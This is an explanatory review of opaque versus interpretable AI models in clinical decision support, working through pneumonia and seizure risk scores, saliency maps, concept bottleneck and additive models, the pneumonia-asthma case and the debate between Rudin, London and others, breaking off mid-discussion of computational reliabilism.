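# Opaque and Interpretable AI in Medicine: Transparency Requirements, Accuracy and the Performance of Clinicians Who Use It

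## Opaque models, interpretable models and clinical decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk of death or a choice of drug. Conventional systems match the patient's characteristics to existing medical knowledge. AI-based systems instead apply models trained on data from earlier patients (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*).

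Many trained models are opaque. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is built so that a person can read from the model itself how it reaches each output. Medicine uses both kinds. Computer scientists, philosophers and clinicians disagree about whether opaque models can serve clinicians and patients well, or whether medicine should prefer interpretable ones.

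### One patient, three kinds of support

Take a man of 72 who comes to an emergency department with a cough, a fever and a respiratory rate of 32 breaths a minute. The doctor suspects pneumonia. In England, NICE, the national body that writes clinical guidelines, expects hospitals to be able to diagnose pneumonia caught outside hospital, chest X-ray included, within four hours of the patient's arrival. It also tells doctors to grade severity with a points score called CURB65, together with their own judgement. The score gives one point for each of five findings:

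- confusion
- blood urea nitrogen above 7 mmol per litre
- a respiratory rate of 30 or more
- low blood pressure (systolic below 90 mmHg, or diastolic 60 or less)
- an age of 65 or more.

NICE puts the risk of death below 3% for a score of 0 or 1, between 3% and 15% for a score of 2, and above 15% for higher scores.

The man is lucid, his blood pressure is normal and his urea is 8. He scores 3, and NICE advises doctors to consider admission at that score. The doctor can work out the score in her head. She can also see that if he had been taking 28 breaths a minute, he would have scored 2, and hospital care at home would have been among the options.

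She can also see what the score leaves out. Cancer is not among the five items, so she knows that she must allow for a tumour herself. *Predicting pneumonia mortality using CURB-65, PSI, and patient characteristics* reports that 24 of the 165 patients with a "low risk" score at one cancer centre (14.6%) died within 28 days. The list does not show why its designers chose these five findings and gave them equal weight, so she has to go to the research behind the score to find out.

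Next, the hospital runs the X-ray through a deep neural network. The network takes the image as a grid of brightness values and multiplies and adds them through many layers, using weights. These are numbers, possibly millions of them, that training has adjusted until the outputs matched the labels on past images. The output is a single number, such as 0.8 for pneumonia. The doctor sees the X-ray, the number and perhaps a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output.

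The doctor cannot see why those regions raised the number. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) shows two saliency maps of the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. In a chest film, the marked area might contain the white patch of an infected lung or something unrelated to disease. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that separated high-risk patients from others very well by their X-rays, but did far worse outside that hospital. It had picked up traces of the machine that Mount Sinai used to image its high-risk intensive-care patients. Such a feature is called a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A doctor with only one film and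 one number would have had little chance of noticing it.

The patient turns out to be allergic to penicillin, and the doctor asks a large language model which antibiotic to give. A language model is also a neural network, trained largely to predict the next fragment of a text, and it writes its answer one fragment at a time. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* includes such models among the systems that now assist clinicians. Suppose the answer recommends levofloxacin and gives the severity of the pneumonia and the allergy as reasons. The doctor can check this against the NICE guideline, which lists levofloxacin for this case and includes a safety warning about that class of drug.

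So she has more to go on than she had with the X-ray network, since she can check each claim in the text. But the model generated the reasons by the same process as the recommendation, and she cannot see whether those reasons led it to recommend the drug. It might have named levofloxacin for any severe pneumonia. She could ask again without mentioning the allergy and see whether the drug changes. That would tell her something about the model's behaviour, but it would not show her the computation.

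### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard apply this distinction to medicine in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

One cause of opacity is secrecy, when a company or a government conceals how the system works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It does not take into account how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A secret pneumonia score with five items would be just as opaque to the doctor, although its designers could explain it quickly.

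Lack of technical training is another source of opacity. Many risk calculators use logistic regression, which weights each of a patient's features, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. A doctor who has never studied such a formula may not be able to read it, even though a statistician can.

The deepest source of opacity is complexity, which Hatherley and colleagues describe as a mismatch between the way people reason and the way these systems optimise over very many dimensions at once. Expertise helps much less here: the engineers who built the X-ray network know its architecture and how they trained it, but they still may not be able to tell why it gave this film a score of 0.8.

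Opacity caused by secrecy, lack of technical training or complexity calls for different remedies. Publishing a model's weights and training data ends secrecy, and teaching gives clinicians the training they lack, but neither does much about complexity, because a doctor who could see every weight in a network would still struggle to explain its output. All three causes can apply to the same model. The owner of a commercial language model may keep its weights and training data private, few clinicians know how the training works, and nobody can fully trace a given sentence back through the weights.

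How opaque a model is also depends on who is trying to understand it. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Carlos Zednik, who writes of "many Black Box Problems—one for every stakeholder". A doctor on the ward may have no use for an explanation that helps the manufacturer's engineers, and little use for one simple enough for the patient.

### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

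Interpretability is a property of the model itself, and CURB65 is an interpretable model. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability can cover every field, because what makes a model readable varies with the problem. For tabular data, such as age and blood results, she takes a small number of terms as a useful sign of interpretability, since people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. She also describes a spectrum that runs from models whose variables a person can grasp all together to models with only a light constraint on their form, for example that the predicted risk must rise as a certain variable rises.

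A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. Examples are saliency maps and the reasons included in a language model's answer. The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes what the model computed. An explanation can make medical sense and persuade a doctor without being faithful. This problem does not arise with an interpretable model, because the model itself is the explanation.

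Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, including its purpose, training data, testing and limits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the word in this sense. Its *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* describes transparency as communicating information that bears on risks and patient outcomes to the people who deal with the device. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that disclosures for decision support software cover the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the vendor developed and validated the algorithm. A vendor can disclose all of this about a model that nobody can follow, because none of it explains how the model turns an image into a score. Conversely, a score may be easy to interpret but come without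 any information about the patients on whom its designers tested it.

Amann and colleagues note that writers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms, and settle on "explainability" for their own paper. Hatherley and colleagues use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* distinguishes the three terms, but defines "transparency" as a process being clear, reproducible and justified, which is more than disclosure. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, find no consensus among experts, regulators and healthcare professionals on what explainability means. Two authors who seem to disagree about whether medical AI must be "explainable" may therefore be using the word for different things, such as a readable model and an overlay on an X-ray.

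### Measuring a model's accuracy

Suppose the X-ray network assesses ten patients, four of whom have pneumonia. It assigns risks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to the four with pneumonia, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to the six without it.

The hospital sets a threshold, say 0.5, to turn risks into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here five of six, or 83%. Moving the threshold can raise one but lower the other. At 0.75, the model no longer raises the false alarm, so specificity rises to 100%, but it also misses the patient with a risk of 0.6, so sensitivity falls to 50%.

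The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so it does not depend on a threshold. Four patients with pneumonia and six without make 24 pairs. The network orders 22 of them correctly. The other two are wrong because the healthy patient at 0.7 ranks above the ill patients at 0.6 and 0.3. The AUC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5 on average.

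Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 20%, about one in five has the condition. Ten patients are too few to check this at each level of risk, but the total is right, since the ten predictions add up to 4.0 and four patients have pneumonia. A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. If every prediction were halved, the order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.92, but the model would predict two cases instead of four and would flag nobody at a threshold of 0.5.

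The same thing happens with real scores. In the cohort of *Early identification of severe community-acquired pneumonia*, 30-day mortality rose with the CURB65 score, from 3.5% at 0 to 11.5% at 1, 18.5% at 2, 26.9% at 3 and 45.0% at 4. (Only 18 patients scored 5, and seven of them died.) The score ranked patients well, but the risks do not match NICE's bands. Of the 460 patients who scored 0 or 1, 39 (8.5%) died, while NICE gives a risk of less than 3% for these scores. Little of this gap is explained by the cohort including certain patients with heavy contact with health services, such as those in long-term care or on dialysis, whom the original validation of CURB65 left out. Without them, the figure is still 7.9%.

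A model can also rank patients by risk better than another model but be worse calibrated. *Expanded CURB-65* compared several scores in patients with community-acquired pneumonia. The Pneumonia Severity Index, a longer score, had an AUC of 0.748 for death within 30 days, against 0.663 for CURB65. But a calibration test found a clear mismatch between predicted and observed deaths for the Pneumonia Severity Index and none for CURB65. The better choice depends on whether a hospital needs to sort patients by risk or tell them their risk.

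Interpretable models also differ in accuracy. *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* tested CURB65 on hospital patients aged 65 and over and found an AUC of 0.672. A new score, CHUBA, also with five items, reached 0.809. One handicap of CURB65 in this group is that every patient gets the point for age, so that item cannot distinguish one patient from another.

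### The model advises and the clinician decides

All these figures describe a model working alone. In practice, a model usually advises a clinician, who makes the final decision. The decision that reaches the patient therefore comes from a human-AI team.

At a threshold of 0.5, the network in the example above is right about eight patients out of ten. Suppose a doctor reads all ten films with the network's output available. If she overrules only its two errors, the team is right about all ten patients. If she accepts both errors and overrules two correct outputs, the team is right about six. Because the network is the same in both cases, the hospital could not learn which result to expect by testing it more thoroughly. Someone would have to observe doctors using it. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that a gain in diagnostic accuracy does not by itself show that patients will do better.

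In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator identified ten principles of good practice for machine learning in medical devices, according to Health Canada's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. One of them concerns "human-AI team performance", in the words of MDR Regulator's trade summary, *Guiding Principles for Transparent Machine Learning in Medical Devices*.

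### The positions in the dispute

Whether opaque models can serve medicine well thus depends partly on the models and partly on the people who use them, and the main positions differ in which they emphasize. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. Others hold that accuracy should decide, because patients are harmed when medicine prefers a simpler model that is more often wrong. Hatherley and colleagues present this argument and answer that they would judge a model by what happens once clinicians act on its output, so a less accurate model may be better if clinicians understand it. Amann and colleagues see value in explaining opaque models after the fact, and would accept performance alone only where no explanation is possible.

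Regulators have emphasized disclosure and the clinician's ability to check the software's recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists one condition that decision support software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device under US law: its purpose must include letting the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

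## The case for building interpretable models

Rudin's argument covers any decision that deeply affects a person's life, whether in court or in hospital. She holds that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, and that developers can usually find an interpretable model that is just as accurate. If both claims are true, a hospital usually gains nothing by choosing an opaque model. Anyone who wants to use one for such decisions should then first have to show that no equally good interpretable model exists.

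### Why she distrusts explanations

The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin argues that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the opaque model for every patient, the hospital could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor cannot tell which group her patient belongs to.

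Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts rearrest. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, an explanation could attribute a high risk of death to a patient's age when the model had used only kidney function, which tends to decline with age. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

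Saliency maps fail in another way because they tend to highlight edges. The maps for different labels can match, as they nearly do for the husky and the flute, even if the model is always wrong. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this similarity.

Rudin also raises two practical problems with black-box models. When a second model is used to explain the black box, anyone troubleshooting the system has to check both. Long input forms also lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. However, an interpretable model with as many inputs would have the same problem.

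All this shows that explanations are imperfect, but not that they are useless. Rudin herself describes a neural network that used the word "portable" on chest X-rays, a shortcut like the one at Mount Sinai, and writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed it. Each explanation method needs to be tested to find out how much it misleads.

### Why an accurate interpretable model may exist

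Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that because every data set is finite, many different models can fit it almost equally well. The models within a chosen distance of the best accuracy form what she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, some of its models are probably close to simple functions, which then belong to the set as well. An interpretable model nearly as accurate as the best one would therefore exist, whether or not anyone has found it.

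She suspects that large Rashomon sets are common because quite different algorithms, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform similarly on the same data. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

The argument makes it likely that such models exist in many fields, but it does not prove that one exists in any given field. Rudin concedes that finding them can be very hard computationally, and it also takes people who know the field. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, and how well it holds elsewhere in medicine has to be tested.

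She also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models exposed false assumptions and faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

### The proposed rule

Rudin asks readers to consider a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. The burden would fall on the organisations that make and sell black boxes. She suggests that selling one when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising.

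This is narrower than a ban on opaque models. A company could still sell an opaque model that was more accurate than every interpretable one. But it could not prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, because nobody can check every possible model. In practice, it could only show that it had searched hard for one and failed. Rudin asks for roughly that in the paper's conclusion, which says policy makers should not accept black boxes without "significant attempts" at interpretable models.

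Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the opacity.

Neither version defines "the same level of performance". One model can rank patients better while another is better calibrated, as happened with the pneumonia scores, and a difference in AUC may be too small to matter. Rudin also admitted that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from work that would benefit society. She had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, though she accepted that one might exist. She was writing in 2018, before clinicians were using large language models, and none of the interpretable models described below can answer a doctor's question in free text.

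### A scoring system for seizures

Some seriously ill patients have seizures that nobody at the bedside can see. An EEG can reveal them by recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous monitoring takes costly equipment and staff, so hospitals need to know which patients to monitor and for how long.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built a score for this purpose from 5,427 recordings made at three hospitals. Rudin was a member of the team. The score, 2HELPS2B, has six items:

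- brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may themselves be part of a seizure (2 points)
- any of three patterns that repeat on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently (1 point)
- a repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second (1 point)
- extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern (1 point)
- isolated spikes or sharp waves (1 point)
- an earlier seizure (1 point).

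Suppose a 58-year-old woman does not wake up after a bleed around the brain. Her husband reports that she has epilepsy, which gives 1 point. In the first hour the EEG shows sharp discharges over the left side, which gives another. They repeat 1.5 times a second, too slowly to earn the point for speed, and she has none of the other features on the list. Her score is 2, and her predicted risk of a seizure is 27%. If the discharges speed up to 2.5 a second, she gains a point and the risk rises to 50%.

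The published risks follow a simple formula, in which s is the score and e is about 2.72:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s))

At a score of 3, the exponent is zero and the risk of a seizure is one half. Each further point multiplies the odds by e, so a point changes the percentage most in the middle of the scale. A neurologist does not need the formula, because a table of the risks fits on a card.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 other patients at six centres. The table compares the predicted risks with the share of patients who had seizures in each study. The last figure for 2020 covers scores of 5 and above.

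| Score | Predicted risk | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804 in the new patients, against 0.819 in the original ones. The predictions held up well, although a score of 2 understated the risk in both groups. The 2020 study also recommended how long to monitor patients, based on their score from the first hour of EEG. That hour is enough for a score of 0, while a score of 1 calls for 12 hours and a score of 2 or more for at least 24. The woman in the example would therefore need at least a day of monitoring. Her neurologist can see that the bleed itself adds no points to her score, and the 2020 study found no significant association between acute structural brain injury and later seizures.

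Doctors have long composed such scores by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM composed this one. It looks for the whole-number points, between −10 and 10, that make the following sum as small as possible:

average prediction error + λ × number of items with points

The number λ sets the penalty for each extra item, so a higher λ gives a score with fewer items. Struck's team also capped the score at six items. A conventional regression under the same limits reached almost the same AUC (0.821), but its predicted risks were off by 8.9% on average, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B.

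When the team lifted the limits, regression produced a model with 21 variables, an AUC of 0.837 and an average calibration error of 2.0%. The short score's AUC was 0.018 lower, but a neurologist can add it up at the bedside. The longer model is not a black box, but an interpretable model and an opaque one could differ by the same amount, and Rudin's rule does not specify whether they would then count as equal.

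### Interpretable networks for images

2HELPS2B uses patterns that a trained reader has already found in the EEG. A network that classifies X-rays has to learn its own patterns from the pixels, and a short list of pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin therefore looks at how experts explain an image to each other, which they do by pointing to parts of it and saying what those parts resemble.

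Chen, Li and colleagues, working with Rudin, built networks that classify images by comparing their parts with prototypes. During training, a special layer picks out these prototypes, which are parts of training images typical of each class. Given a new image, the network scores how similar its parts are to every prototype, multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class. It then chooses the class with the highest total. In Rudin's example, the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks from which the team derived them, though harder to train.

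Rudin and colleagues applied case-based reasoning to breast masses on mammograms in 2021. In an invented example, the model compares the edge of a new mass with two prototypes from past cases. The spiky edge of a cancer has a weight of 3 towards "malignant", and the smooth edge of a harmless cyst has a weight of −2. The new edge has a similarity of 0.8 to the spiky prototype and 0.1 to the smooth one, so the total is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.2, which favours cancer. The radiologist sees all three edges and the numbers, so she can discount the match to the spiky prototype if the new "spiky edge" is a fold of skin.

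Unlike a saliency map, this display contains quantities that the network used. The final sum is interpretable, but the steps before it are only partly so, because the network computes similarity with an internal measure that the radiologist cannot interpret. She can see that the network matched two edges and still not know whether the match was based on their spikes or on the brightness of the film.

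A concept bottleneck model uses named findings instead of old images. Radiologists first label the training X-rays with concepts such as "white patch in the lung" or "fluid around the lung". One part of the model learns to estimate each concept from the image, and another part, often a simple formula, predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. The model is called a "bottleneck" because all the information has to pass through the named concepts.

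Take a model with this formula for the log-odds of pneumonia, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = −3 + 4 × patch + 1 × fluid

For one film, the network estimates the probability of a patch at 0.9 and of fluid at 0.2. These give log-odds of 0.8, or a risk of 69%. The radiologist recognises the "patch" as a shadow cast by something outside the lung and sets that concept to zero. The log-odds drop to −2.8 and the risk to 6%. She can correct the model in the terms she would use with a colleague, which she could not do with a saliency map.

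This design requires radiologists to spend time labeling concepts, and it can miss a sign of disease that nobody thought to name. The step from pixels to concepts also remains opaque. The model might estimate 0.9 for "patch" because of marks from a portable X-ray machine, in which case the score would reflect a shortcut rather than a medical finding. A radiologist can catch this error when the film plainly shows no patch, but will find it harder when the film is ambiguous.

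### Curves that a clinician can edit

For tables with dozens of measurements, a generalised additive model allows more detail than a score. It replaces the fixed points with curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also includes pairs of features. For the risk of death it has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the same baseline for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two features together and can be shown as a coloured grid. The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much they improve the model and keeps the most useful ones. The pneumonia model in the paper had 46 features and kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs.

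The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. If every other curve contributes nothing, a patient under 50 has log-odds of −2.47, or a risk of about 8%, and an 86-year-old has log-odds of −1.85, or a risk of about 14%.

On the curve, risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, and appears to fall after 100. Caruana's team suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They doubt that the fall after 100 is real, since the data contain very few patients of that age and the error bars are wide. A clinician who agrees can redraw the end of the curve so that it never falls, a repair that *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists for this problem. The model then uses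 the new values for the oldest patients, and the other 55 graphs don't change.

Reading the graphs also reveals faults in the data. The heart-rate curve had a strange gap, and the team found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had evidently treated these rates as normal and recorded them as zero, the same value used for rates that nobody had measured.

### Pneumonia and asthma

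The most famous argument for interpretable medical models comes from the same data. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and the others could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

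The researchers also tried a system that learns readable rules. It was less accurate, but they noticed that one of its rules linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, even though doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than the general population. A program that used this prediction to decide on admission might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

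The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing. They could have fixed that error, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about other patterns of this kind that they could not see. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the networks might rate them as low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let anyone find the weight for asthma and change it.

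In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the data set on which the networks had led by 0.02. It held 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352, with these results:

| Model | AUC for death from pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (an ensemble method) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 |
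| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The best readable model thus narrowly beat two opaque ones, though the comparison did not include a neural network. The readable model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see it in a graph, which they could delete or redraw so that asthma raised the risk. Two other graphs looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. The rule-based system had not revealed these two patterns. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list. According to the abstract, the networks of the 1990s had probably learned these patterns without anyone knowing.

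The philosopher Alex John London interprets the case differently. The data recorded who died under standard care, and asthmatic patients did die less often under that care. The prediction was therefore correct for hospitals that go on treating patients as before. It was wrong only as an estimate of how much danger a patient would be in without treatment. London adds that this problem is not specific to asthma, because every patient's outcome reflects the care received. With fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He recommends working out which judgements a data set can support, testing the model for exactly those, and permitting no other use.

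Caruana agrees with much of this. His 2022 slides describe the unedited model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but say it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. He disagrees about how a hospital would notice that it was asking the wrong question.

The case favours interpretability on that point. The project was meant to decide which patients to admit, but its data could not support such decisions. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and showed the same pattern. A trial might have revealed it, but asthmatic patients might have died in the process. The researchers learned of it from a readable rule that doctors knew made no sense.

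The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned the same pattern, so the case does not show that opacity caused the error. The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned it too, but no one demonstrated this. The model that revealed the problem was never accurate enough to be a candidate for the final system. A hospital could therefore train an interpretable model to inspect its data and still deploy an opaque one, but it would have to guess what else the opaque model had learned, as the researchers did.

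Editing also has a limit, because a doctor who redraws the asthma graph chooses the new value by judgement and cannot confirm it with the old data. The edited model may well score worse on those data because they still contain the pattern she removed.

### Causal readings and the allure of simplicity

Doctors can misinterpret a curve even when it is easy to read. For example, a doctor might conclude from the age graph that something happens to the body at 67. Caruana and colleagues warn against such readings because their models describe correlations, and adding or removing a feature and retraining the model could change the shape of the other curves.

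Their second model shows how harmful the mistake could be. It predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and it gave one patient a risk of 93%. The six largest contributions all came from drugs, among them prednisone and several used in chemotherapy. Together they added more than 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. A doctor who took the graphs to show causes might withhold the drugs. More likely, the patient had a cancer that was not responding well to treatment, and the drugs were a sign of it.

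London makes this a general objection. He argues that where the causes are unknown, being able to read a model's associations is of unclear value and may tempt people to use the model for untested tasks. An opaque model is less tempting because it displays no curve to misread. But doctors can also draw causal conclusions from a bare list of important features, and a readable model at least lets a sceptical colleague point to the graph and dispute it.

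Simple scores also spread easily to new uses. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applied 2HELPS2B to routine EEGs, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examined whether it is linked to recovery of consciousness and death in hospital. How well the score predicts seizures on continuous EEG does not show how well it works for these purposes, so it still needs testing for each one, even though its six items are easy to read.

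In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Grote (2023) defends interpretable design on narrower grounds than Rudin. He considers opacity in a medical model a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works outside the setting where it was developed, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it. He compares explaining opaque models, trusting them because they are reliable, and building interpretable ones, and finds the last approach the most promising. Rudin's rule, however, forbids an opaque model whenever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Grote would have little reason to object to the opaque model in that case if it worked well across hospitals and clinicians decided well with it.

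## The case for using opaque models that are well tested

Alex John London's warning against reading causes into a model is part of his larger argument, published in 2019, that doctors should rely on a model because tests show that it works. He thinks such tests are often more trustworthy in medicine than any explanation. On this view, a hospital may use a model that nobody understands, provided that it has performed well in tests of the task in question.

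### Medicine without mechanisms

London opposes the view that medical computer programs must be able to answer the questions a doctor can ask a specialist, such as whether the specialist considered some finding and how much it mattered. William Swartout took this view in 1983, when he demanded that programs justify their advice by sound medical principles.

London thinks this standard suits structural engineering. An engineer knows which forces act on a bridge, can calculate how a design will behave under load, and can explain each choice to the client. Doctors know far less about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, but London describes its mechanism as still uncertain.

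Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much of the breast as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this was false. A mistaken theory of drug action led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed cancer and died than in the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had a theory behind it.

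He considers doctors' own judgement opaque too. Patients on a ward often differ from those in trials, so doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and many more factors. They may be unable to say which of these they relied on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A hospital can at least measure a computer model's errors over thousands of cases and reduce them.

London also questions what "interpretable" means. If it only requires that someone can give reasons for a decision afterwards, both human and machine decisions qualify, but if it requires that someone can step through the whole calculation, most human decisions don't qualify and neither do those of neural networks.

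Hatherley and colleagues grant that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, but point out that interpretable ones may still have advantages that justify preferring them. Not knowing how a treatment works is also different from not knowing why a particular patient should have it. A doctor who gives aspirin for a headache may not be able to describe the chemistry, but she knows that the patient is in pain and that aspirin relieves pain. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

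### The "lethal prejudice"

London accepts that a less accurate model might bring patients other benefits. But he writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that those benefits offset the risk.

Suppose two models screen for a cancer and raise equally many false alarms, but the opaque model detects 92% of cancers and the interpretable one 88%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the opaque model misses 80 and the interpretable one 120. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model purely on principle accepts 40 more missed cancers, so London's charge applies to it.

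Suppose that doctors who can follow the interpretable model catch 60 of its 120 misses, while doctors using the opaque model catch only 10 of its 80. The hospital then misses 60 cancers with the interpretable model and 70 with the opaque one. Choosing the interpretable model would not be prejudice, because the hospital would have evidence of a benefit that outweighs the model's lower accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues base their reply to London on this possibility.

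The charge doesn't apply to equally accurate models either. Rudin's strict rule covers only that case, so London's phrase does not refute it. They differ mainly over how often accuracy and interpretability conflict, and over what a hospital should demand before it buys. Rudin wants a serious search for an interpretable model. London wants proof that the chosen model works, and he asks for a good deal of it:

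- Regulators should limit each system to its tested tasks, much as a drug has approved indications.
- They should discourage likely uses that nobody has tested.
- Developers should look for the conditions under which accuracy breaks down, using several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals.
- Before deployment, researchers should compare the system with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to them.
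- Where people and machines do the same task, studies should compare how well each does it.
- After deployment, hospitals should audit the system and measure its accuracy again as clinical conditions change.

A high AUC on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied the training data meets almost none of these demands, so London's position gives little support to many models that a company might call "validated". He also thinks the limits on use protect against arbitrary power, because experts could otherwise use an opaque system to impose preferences that nobody has had a chance to dispute.

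### Trust in a reliable process

London says what kind of testing a model needs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why passing such tests would justify believing its output. They apply computational reliabilism, a theory Durán had developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. On this theory, a doctor may believe a result without following the process that produced it, as long as that process gives trustworthy results most of the time.

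Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Imagine two such systems, each of which got its first 20 doses right. One did so because it is reliable and the other by luck. Their record so far is identical, but they differ in what to expect next:

P(next doses are right | reliable process) > P(next doses are right | earlier doses were right by luck)

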